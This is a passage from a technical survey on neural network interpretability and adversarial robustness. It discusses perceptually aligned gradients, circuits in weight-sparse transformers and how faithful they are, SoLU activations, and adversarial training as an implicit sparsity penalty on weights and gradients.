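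Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed this circularity. Their loss rewards only the direction of the gradients, for every class, and training uses no attacks or robust networks. In the simplest version, the target for a class is *r* − *x*, where *r* is an arbitrary training image of that class and *x* is the current image. Another version uses the average image of the class. The most elaborate version gets its targets by subtracting a diffusion model's general gradient from its gradient for the class, which estimates the best classifier's gradient. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

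| Training | Clean images | L2 budget 0.5 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Targets from one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Targets from class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Targets from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

The diffusion targets gave nearly as much L2 robustness as adversarial training but lowered clean accuracy more. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labeled training images, networks trained with them reached 66.0% accuracy under L2 attack, compared with 46.3% for the best adversarially trained network. Giving the gradient term more weight improved both the gradients and the robustness. Adding the term to L2 adversarial training raised accuracy under L2 attack from 60.8% to 61.7%.

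This is the best evidence that the connection runs in both directions. But the success of the one-image targets suggests that the gradients don't need to be meaningful to people. The difference *r* − *x* is the gradient of −½‖*x* − *r*‖², so a score with this gradient direction everywhere depends only on how far the image is from *r*. Training toward such targets pushes the network to compare each image with a fixed template, and small perturbations hardly change the distance to a template. Much of the robustness could therefore come from having a simple target function. The content of the targets still matters, especially in a vision transformer, where accuracy under L2 attack was 15.5% with one-image targets and 61.0% with diffusion targets.

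Another line of work starts from explanations that stay the same under attack. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) considered maps whose values add up to the class score. If the correct class has a score of 8 and a rival has 2, a successful attack has to close a gap of 6, so the two classes' maps together must change by at least 6. Training that keeps both maps stable therefore makes attacks harder. Because this follows from how the maps add up, it would hold even if they looked like random noise and made no sense to people.

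The experiments of Noack and Ganz support the idea that clean gradients and robustness have a common cause in how the network's output responds to its input. A network that responds mainly to realistic changes has cleaner gradients and is harder to attack, whether it was trained for clean gradients or for robustness. Both kinds of training affect hidden neurons only through the class scores and their gradients, so a network with polysemantic neurons could meet either objective as well as one whose neurons each have a single meaning.

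## The view that sparse networks are easier to read

Weight sparsity directly limits the connections between hidden neurons. The basic argument for it is that a neuron with fewer connections is easier to describe. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, each neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, and a complete description would have to account for all 1,536. If a neuron had only ten, a person could go through them one at a time. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to make networks easier to understand by training them with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections.

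Another argument is that training a sparse network should tend to put each concept in one neuron. Suppose a concept depends on three inputs and three later neurons use it. A single neuron can represent it with six weights, while ten neurons that represent it together, each with the same connections, need 60. If the number of nonzero weights is limited, as it isn't in a dense network, using the extra 54 here leaves fewer for the rest of the network.

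Both arguments rest on assumptions. A short list of connections explains a neuron only if whatever is at the other end of each connection also has a clear meaning. Putting a concept in one neuron takes few connections only if the concept depends on few others. This excludes concepts that rely on faint evidence spread over hundreds of inputs, like the weak inputs in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues. The network also needs enough neurons to give each concept its own, and training has to find the arrangement that uses few connections. *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, a short note by one of the researchers who developed the method, adds that sparse weights guarantee sparse connections between features if the neurons and channels are themselves the features.

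### Training with most weights at zero

The main test of these arguments is the study by Gao and colleagues, who trained small transformers to predict Python code. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, whose positions are called channels. Every layer reads from these channels and adds its results to them. An MLP layer has neurons like those in the digit classifier and works on one token at a time. An attention layer uses units called heads to move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. It copies the values to the current token, giving the most weight to those whose keys match the query.

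Gao and colleagues suspect that a dense model approximates a much larger, untangled sparse one, so they made their models wider than usual and limited the number of nonzero weights. After each update, the training program keeps the same share of weights in every matrix and sets the smaller ones to zero. A zeroed weight is still included in the next update and can return if it becomes large enough. The program starts with a dense network and steadily lowers the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, which gave better results than starting sparse. It also avoids leaving any neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights, because neurons with too few connections tend to stop responding to any input.

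The model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the most recent token. Gao and colleagues added it so that the sparse weights would not have to memorize which tokens commonly follow each other. The table is easy to understand, but it means the sparse part doesn't carry out the whole computation.

### Isolating the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark, to match the opening one. In another, it closes a list with one bracket or two. In a third, the correct continuation depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

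To find the circuit for a task, they gave each node *i* an adjustable number *τ*ᵢ. A node here is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The node stays in the circuit if *τ*ᵢ is positive. Otherwise its activation is fixed at its average value. With the model's weights frozen, a program then looks for the values that minimize

$$L_{\text{task}}(\tau) + \lambda\,\cdot\,(\text{number of nodes with } \tau_i > 0)$$

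where *λ* sets the price of keeping a node. The choice between keeping and removing a node has no useful gradient, so the program substitutes the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve. Gao and colleagues tried 256 settings of this search for each model and task. They usually required a task loss of 0.15, which a model reaches by giving the right answer a probability of about 86% each time.

They compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges, meaning nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. Part of this difference comes from counting edges. If 20 neurons in a circuit read from 20 channels, a dense model has 400 edges between them, whether or not all 400 matter, while a sparse model has only the few that training left nonzero. Counting nodes would be a fairer test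 of whether the model concentrates a task in a few places.

Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. When they removed a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task fell sharply. The circuits are therefore, in a limited sense, both sufficient and necessary, since the model can do the task with little else and does it badly without them.

Making a model sparser without changing its size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. Doubling the width gives each matrix four times as many positions for those weights and halves the average number of connections per neuron. This improvement is good evidence for the argument about concepts, because the wider model has more neurons but no more connections.

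Other findings are less favorable. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues also tested whether each node in a circuit could work with only two activation values, "on" and "off". Such a node is easier to describe than one whose exact activation matters. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, the opposite of the result for circuit size.

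### How one model closes a quotation mark

The clearest circuit Gao and colleagues found has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it chooses whether to close a string with a double or single quote. In the code `print("hello`, for example, the model treats the opening parenthesis and quotation mark as one token and has to choose which quote comes after `hello`.

1. Each token has a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, which starts off the residual stream. One channel marks an opening double quote and another marks an opening single quote.
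2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is a quote detector, whose result in channel 985 is positive for either kind of quote. The other is a quote-type classifier, whose result in channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. Much later in the model, an attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value.
4. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the token where the quote detector was active. It ignores the word "hello" and copies the quote type from the opening quote.
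5. A positive result raises the score of the closing double quote, and a negative one raises the score of the closing single quote.

Gao and colleagues checked the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value for all text, including text unrelated to the task. The model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably matter for other text, but a person could still inspect them all.

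Few circuits are this tidy. In the one that counts brackets, the embedding of an open bracket writes to three channels. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to another channel, as a measure of how deeply the list is nested. A second head turns on only when the average is high enough for a nested list. These components have 1,500 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

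Even so, this explanation led to the prediction that the model would close too few brackets on long lists. Suppose every open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two brackets. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should close only one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment caused the reverse mistake of closing too many. Correct predictions about new inputs are better evidence for an explanation than a small circuit is, because the method for finding circuits is not designed to produce such predictions.

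### Cost, and ways to reach dense models

Sparse models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of the difference is due to hardware. Graphics processors are fast because they have special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think that better software could close part of this gap but never all of it.

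OpenAI also found it difficult to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Its goal is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which it released in 2020 with 175 billion weights. It acknowledges that large parts of the computation are unexplained even in the small sparse models.

A cheaper use for a sparse model might be to explain a dense one that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried this with "bridges", which translate between the activations of the two models before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder from dense to sparse activations and a decoder in the other direction. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, partly to make the translations accurate and partly to make the models interchangeable. For the second purpose, the program runs the dense model up to layer *i*, translates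 its activations, and lets the sparse model finish. One term of the loss is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\; S_i(f_i(h_i))\big)$$

Here *h*ᵢ stands for the dense model's activations before layer *i*, *f*ᵢ for the encoder, *S*ᵢ for the rest of the sparse model, and *y* for the dense model's own predictions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of predictions differ. A similar term covers switches from the sparse model to the dense one.

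To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed a single channel in the sparse model, which represents the type of quotation mark, and carried the change over to the dense model. When they set the channel to its value for a single quote while the code contained a double quote, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel that distinguishes `while True` from `return True` had a weaker effect. These two preliminary results suggest that the bridges match concepts in the two models, but the dense model could still compute those concepts differently.

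In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated each weight matrix *W* of a trained dense model by a product of two sparse matrices, *AB*, without using a second model. This inserts a row of units between the layer's inputs and outputs, and each new unit has few connections on either side. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices this way and then retrained the nonzero values.

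For comparison, Yan and colleagues trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The two models had almost the same loss (3.44 and 3.45), but the factored model needed less than 1% as much training text, not counting the text already used to train GPT-2. On two of four tasks, both models had circuits of similar quality. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly reduced its performance and sometimes improved it, so the circuit was not necessary. This result counts only slightly against Gao and colleagues' method, because about 32% of the weights in the model trained from scratch were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues did not make the activations sparse. The result does suggest that moderate weight sparsity may not be enough.

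Yan and colleagues also factored one matrix exactly, with no zeros in the factors, and needed more connections to reach the same task performance. They conclude that sparse connections, rather than factoring itself, make the circuits small. However, each unit in the exact version starts with 3,840 connections, so counting connections was almost certain to favor the sparse version.

### Whether the circuits match the model

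A small circuit that performs a task may still work differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on simple English stories. Drori first confirmed much of the original result, measuring circuits by their number of nodes, which avoids the bias in counting edges. On two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

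Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the right continuation was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The model had never learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore create a behavior by choosing which nodes to remove. Earlier studies had found that removing the right parts of a network can make it do well on image tasks even if its weights are random.

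Some nodes also changed roles. One node responded negatively to female names in one circuit but positively to male names in the full model. Another detected questions in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question. In the full model, an attention head attended from the last word to the name. In a pruned circuit, the head gave equal weight to every word, which worked only because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive on everything except names.

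The most telling test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. On new sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero because they were choosing the opposite of the second person's gender.

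Pruned circuits can also reach a low loss through a shortcut in the transformer's final layers. Before it makes a prediction, the model rescales its activations to a standard size. If pruning removes most nodes, the remaining few write little to the residual stream, but the rescaling amplifies their contribution. When Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. With the scale fixed, they generalized better in one model and worse in another.

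Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. In an important departure from the original experiments, Drori set removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, although it would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task.

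Gao and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that their circuits do not meet the strictest standard of faithfulness, causal scrubbing. Under this standard, replacing an irrelevant node's activation with its value on any other text should make no difference, and nodes with the same claimed meaning should be interchangeable. They argue that replacing the activation with its average is a reasonable substitute for the first condition, and they point out that removing a circuit ruins performance. But that result does not answer Drori's objection, because a node can be essential to the full model while playing a different role there than in the isolated circuit. The bracket predictions are a better defense because Gao and colleagues confirmed them in the full model, though only for one circuit.

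A reply below Drori's post proposes a stricter way to prune. After the program chooses which nodes to keep, an opponent restores whichever combination of the other nodes raises the loss most. A circuit that works only because particular nodes were removed would then fail. The opponent needs some limits, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Nobody has yet shown whether the sixteenfold advantage holds under this test.

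### Explaining single connections

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids the problem by studying individual weights, without using circuits or tasks. The study sets one nonzero weight at a time to zero and records where the model's predictions change in a large body of text. A language model then reads the most affected passages and proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each a small program. For example, one weight mattered when the current word was "import" or "from".

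To score a rule *f*, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies and see how much of the damage this repairs. If *L*₀ is the loss of the intact model, *L*∅ the loss without the weight, and *L*_f the loss with the weight restored only where *f* applies, then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

They also restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should repair almost nothing. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, since a rule that always applies would repair everything without explaining anything. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that have a passing rule.

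| Model | Same text | One new sample of text | Reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strict test widens the gap because many of the rules for dense models succeeded only because of a particular sample. Individual weights in a dense model also tend to have tiny effects, which are hard to measure. Their small size cannot explain the whole difference, since sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size.

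This is the most direct evidence that a person can read a sparse network's connections, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. The true share of readable weights may be higher than the remaining 15%, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and so miss weights that respond to meaning or to something much earlier in the text. But a rule only identifies when a weight matters and doesn't explain what it contributes.

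The method can reveal detail that a description of a whole neuron would miss. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The researchers found a separate rule for each weight, and several of the rules pick out numbers with a particular digit count.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models describe a computation about as sparsely as the directions from a sparse autoencoder do. This challenges an assumption behind all of these comparisons, that such neurons are a poor place to look for circuits. If so, dense models are less tangled than the case for sparse training implies, at least when a researcher looks at one behavior at a time. Sparsely trained models would still be easier to check in one respect, because each neuron has few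 connections. That advantage depends on sparsity during training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer after training made its weights more modular but not its computation.

### Building in sparse activations

A network can also have sparse activations by design. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its activation. An ordinary function such as ReLU treats each neuron separately, whereas the softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete:

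$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is neuron *i*'s share of a total in which large values dominate. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents a concept with the sums (4, 0, 0, 0). The first neuron's share is 95%, so its activation is 3.8, and the others stay at zero. If the layer instead spreads the concept evenly as (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, each neuron's share is 25% and each activation is 0.5. The vector's length drops from 4 to 1. Spreading a concept over many neurons therefore weakens its signal, so training should favor giving each important concept one neuron.

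*Softmax Linear Units* tested this with human ratings in randomized, blinded experiments. At a quick look, raters found an understandable concept, phrase or category for a substantially larger share of neurons in the SoLU models than in ordinary ones, with little or no loss in model performance. Blinding guards against wishful thinking, but the ratings rest on a quick inspection, and a neuron can look clear in the text that activates it most and still respond more weakly to other things.

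Elhage and colleagues themselves warn about such weak responses, and call SoLU "a double-edged sword". It makes some features easy to study because they line up with neurons, but they suspect that many others do not and are still essential to the model's performance. To keep the models accurate, they had to rescale the activations after the competition. Rescaling can restore signals that SoLU has made small, so a spread-out feature can survive in activations that an inspector would dismiss as noise. More neurons with clear meanings may therefore give a researcher a false sense of having understood the layer. *Interpretability Isn't Free*, an essay that quotes the warning, takes it as a hint that part of the problem has no solution.

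The rescaling step shows that pressure for sparse activations can fail to remove superposition. That pressure might even create polysemantic neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) notes that Lecomte and colleagues showed neurons can become polysemantic without the shortage of space that drives superposition in the toy models. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), they identify one cause as regularization, a penalty added to the loss to keep a network simple.

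Before training, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. During training, a penalty on the activations pushes the network to represent each feature with as few neurons as possible, usually just the one that happened to start with the largest weight. Sometimes two features end up on the same neuron. If their weights have opposite signs and the features never occur together, they form a harmless antipodal pair, and training does not push them onto separate neurons.

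A rough count shows how often this can happen. If 100 features each settle on one of *m* neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

$$\frac{100\cdot 99}{2m}$$

With 1,000 neurons, or ten per feature, about five pairs of features still share a neuron, and about half of those pairs have opposite signs. With 10,000 neurons, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron falls to 0.5. On this account, adding neurons reduces the number of polysemantic neurons only gradually, and a stronger penalty would not separate features that already share a neuron.

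## How adversarial training acts as a sparsity penalty

In a linear classifier, training against an L∞ attacker works much like penalizing the sum of the absolute weights, a standard way to make a model sparse. In a deep network, the corresponding penalty applies to the input gradient instead of the weights, so adversarial training can make explanations sparse while the network stays dense.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

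Suppose a linear classifier has the score *w* · *x* + *b*, and the two classes are labeled +1 and −1. The margin is the score times the correct label *y*, so it is positive when the answer is right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far an attacker with an L∞ budget can lower it:

1. A perturbation *δ* changes the margin by *y*(*w* · *δ*), which is a sum of terms *y w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ, one for each input.
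2. Each *δ*ᵢ lies between −*ε* and *ε*, so its term can be as low as −*ε*|*w*ᵢ|. The attacker achieves this by moving the input by the full *ε* in the direction that counts against the correct label.
3. An L∞ budget limits each input separately, so the attacker can do this to all of them at once. The margin then falls by *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights, which is their L1 norm.

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

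For images, the true worst case can be slightly better than this, because pixels have to stay between black and white.

Suppose the label is +1 and the bias is zero. One feature has value 1 and weight 1, and ten weak features each have value 0.2 and weight 0.2. The clean margin is 1 + 10 × 0.04 = 1.4 with the weak features and 1 without them, so ordinary training favors keeping them. The L1 norm of the weights is 3 with the weak features and 1 without them. At a budget of 0.25, the worst-case margin is 1.4 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.65 with the weak features and 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75 without them, so adversarial training favors dropping them.

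Each weak feature adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the clean margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Shrinking the weight reduces both products by the same factor, so the attacker's would still be larger. A feature whose weight has the right sign improves the worst-case margin only if the feature's value is larger than the attacker's budget. If the value is smaller, the best weight is zero.

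Training with an L2 budget, by contrast, makes weights smaller without making many of them zero. The attacker has to divide a fixed total length among the inputs, and the margin falls by *ε* times the L2 norm of the weights. In the example, keeping the weak features raises the worst-case margin from 0.17 to 0.42 under an L2 budget of 0.83, which is the length of the largest perturbation that an L∞ budget of 0.25 allows on eleven inputs. Shrinking a weight that is already small hardly changes the L2 norm, but it lowers the L1 norm by the full amount.

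### A penalty inside the loss

An ordinary L1 penalty adds a multiple of the L1 norm to the loss. In adversarial training, the norm is inside the loss function *g*:

$$\text{L1 penalty: } \; g(-\text{margin})+\lambda\|w\|_1 \qquad\quad \text{adversarial: } \; g(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-\text{margin})$$

For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, *g*(*z*) is log(1 + *e*ᶻ). Its slope is close to 1 when the answer is badly wrong and close to 0 when the answer is right by a wide margin. At a budget of 0.25, the downward push on the L1 norm has a strength of 0.086 for an example with a worst-case margin of 0.65, but 0.0017 for one with a worst-case margin of 5. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty can therefore fade once the classifier is confident enough, while an ordinary L1 penalty never does. They also warn that adversarial training worsens the fit of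 a model that already fits the data poorly.

Adversarial training and an ordinary weight penalty also treat the overall size of the weights differently. Doubling every weight doubles both the clean margin and the attacker's effect on it, so the worst-case margin doubles too. If that margin is positive, the adversarial loss falls, whereas an ordinary penalty would discourage the change. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, describe adversarial training as shifting the data relative to the loss, and a weight penalty as rescaling the loss.

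In linear regression, where the model predicts a number, L∞ adversarial training very closely resembles the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods on data from 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements from each to predict how the disease would progress. As the adversarial budget or the L1 penalty increased, both methods set coefficients to zero in nearly the same way. The paper also proves that, under some conditions on the data and the size of the coefficients, the two solutions are identical for a suitable choice of penalty.

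The adversarial loss for one example in this setting is

$$\big(|y-x\cdot w|+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2 = (y-x\cdot w)^2 + 2\varepsilon\,|y-x\cdot w|\,\|w\|_1+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2$$

The middle term grows with the prediction error, so noisier data bring a stronger penalty. Consistent with this, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a good budget can be chosen without knowing how noisy the data are, whereas choosing a good Lasso penalty requires knowing the noise level. They also found that when there are more inputs than examples, adversarial training below a certain budget fits the training data exactly and picks the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. The Lasso only approaches such a fit as its penalty goes to zero.

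### From sparse weights to sparse explanations

The example with ten weak features has fixed weights, and does not show that training would remove them. Chalasani and colleagues studied how the weights of a one-layer classifier change during adversarial training. They first shifted each feature so that its average is *a*ᵢ for one class and −*a*ᵢ for the other, and called the size of *a*ᵢ the strength of the feature. For a convex loss, and a feature that is independent of the others once the label is known, they proved that one training step changes the size of a nonzero weight on average by

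$$\text{average change in } |w_i| \;\le\; \bar g'\,\big(a_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where *ḡ′* is the average slope of the loss on the attacked examples, and the step has a learning rate of 1. If a feature's strength is below the budget, its weight shrinks on average. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks even faster. If the strength is above the budget, a small weight with the right sign grows. A strength of 0.2 and a budget of 0.25 give a factor of −0.05, compared with +0.2 in ordinary training. In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker's budget is twice the strength of each weak input, so all the weak weights shrink.

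The theorem describes an average training step, not the final weights. The effect also weakens as the classifier improves, because the slope *ḡ′* falls. If a weight reaches exactly zero, the next step on average moves it away in proportion to *a*ᵢ. The theorem therefore predicts many weights close to zero, but not necessarily at zero.

Chalasani and colleagues then connected weights with explanations. For a one-layer model *F*, they showed that the integrated gradient of input *i*, relative to a baseline *u*, is

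$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \big(F(x)-F(u)\big)\,\frac{w_i\,(x_i-u_i)}{w\cdot(x-u)}$$

Each input's share of the change in output equals its share of the change in the weighted sum. An input with zero weight gets no share, so in these models sparse weights always give sparse explanations. With a baseline of zeros, the strong feature in the example gets 71% and each weak one gets 2.9%. If training removes the weak features, the strong one gets 100%.

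They also proved that, for one-layer models, the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty for unstable explanations. When a perturbation changes the loss, integrated gradients attribute that change to the individual inputs. The penalty is the largest sum of the absolute values of these attributions that a permitted perturbation can produce. This sum equals the worst-case increase in the loss, because the attributions add up to the change in the loss and, in the worst case, every input pushes the loss up.

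The experiments compared adversarial training with an ordinary L1 penalty on five datasets. Mushroom describes mushrooms by 22 properties, such as color, and the task is to tell which are edible. Spambase describes 4,601 emails by 57 numbers. The models were logistic regressions for these two datasets and convolutional networks for the image datasets. The table gives the increase in the Gini index of integrated gradients relative to ordinary training, and the loss of accuracy on clean data in percentage points.

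| Dataset | Gini increase, adversarial | Accuracy loss, adversarial | Gini increase, L1 penalty | Accuracy loss, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |

In the logistic regressions, the two methods give almost the same sparsity, as the derivation predicts. In the convolutional networks, adversarial training increases sparsity 4 to 15 times as much as the penalty does. The accuracy losses in a row are not always equal, but when Chalasani and colleagues varied the budget and the penalty, adversarial training gave the better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. DeepSHAP, a different attribution method, gave similar results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

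The increases on MNIST are small partly because most of each image is black. With a black baseline, the factor *x*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ makes the attribution of every black pixel zero, whatever the network has learned, which leaves little room for improvement. The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is probably small because the attack was weak. The stated budget of 1.0 must refer to the 0-to-255 scale, which makes it an eighth of the budget that Mądry and colleagues used.

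### Why the weights of a deep network can stay dense

For small perturbations, the loss of a deep network is roughly linear around an image. The argument for the linear classifier then applies with the input gradient in place of the weights:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight vector, so penalizing the gradient also penalizes the weights. With a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the gradient is the sum of each active neuron's input weights times its output weight. Adversarial training rewards a zero gradient at a pixel equally whether no active neuron uses that pixel or several use it and their effects cancel, as in the five-neuron network C.

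Sparse weights don't guarantee sparse gradients either. In a convolutional network, even a filter with a single nonzero weight takes input from nearly every pixel, because the network applies it at every position. This may be one reason the L1 penalty helped the image networks of Chalasani and colleagues so little.

An L1 penalty on the weights of a deep network also overestimates the damage an attacker can do. Goodfellow and colleagues note that one perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every class at once, let alone many hidden neurons. They successfully trained an MNIST network with an adversarial budget of 0.25. When they instead put an L1 penalty on its first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network could not get below 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients let it learn but did not improve its accuracy on new images.

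Adversarial training can leave a network's weights dense, but *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports that adversarially trained networks often have many layers with sparse weights. The study's goal was to prove that no permitted perturbation changes a network's answer, which is easier when the network has fewer connections. Adversarial training alone did not make the weights sparse enough, but adding an L1 penalty and removing small weights made the proofs much easier.

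Lunk and colleagues extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer. They considered what happens as the training set and the hidden layer grow while the budget and the penalty on squared weights shrink together. In this limit, many classifiers may be equally accurate, and they proved that training selects one that minimizes

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) \;+\; \alpha\,[f]$$

The first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient over the data *μ*. The second, [*f*], measures how large the weights must be to represent the function, and *α* depends on how fast the two settings shrink. Lunk and colleagues expect the gradient to be zero at many data points and sparse at those near the decision boundary.

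The proof applies only to two-class problems and uses a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain losses. No comparable theory exists for ordinary deep networks, but experiments on them fit the prediction. In CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training with even a small L∞ budget made the gradients sparser and hardly affected accuracy. A stronger penalty on squared weights did not make the gradients sparser on the Hoyer measure.

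### Choosing the norm to shape the gradient

If the attacker's norm determines the penalty on the gradient, researchers can choose the attack that produces the kind of gradient they want. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed budget by a cost *h*(*δ*), which the attacker has to subtract from the increase in the loss. With the linear approximation, the best attack gives

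$$\max_\delta\big\{L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)-h(\delta)\big\}=L(x)+h^{*}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

The penalty on the gradient is *h*\*, the Fenchel conjugate of *h*. If *h* is zero for changes within the L∞ budget and infinite outside it, *h*\* is the L1 penalty. If *h* instead limits the length of the change within each patch of the image, *h*\* is a group penalty, which favors gradients concentrated in a few whole patches. The elastic net penalty, which combines the L1 norm with the squared L2 norm, comes from an *h* that is zero for small changes to each pixel and rises for larger ones.

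Gong and colleagues trained networks on ImageNette with each version. They measured the Gini index and DiffROAR, a test similar to Remove and Retrain that compares the highest-ranked pixels with the lowest-ranked ones. Higher DiffROAR values mean the gradient ranks pixels better.

| Penalty on the gradient | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 46.5% | 1.81% | 89.0% |
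| L1, budget 0.01 | 56.7% | 2.95% | 90.5% |
| L1, budget 0.05 | 62.0% | 2.12% | 84.1% |
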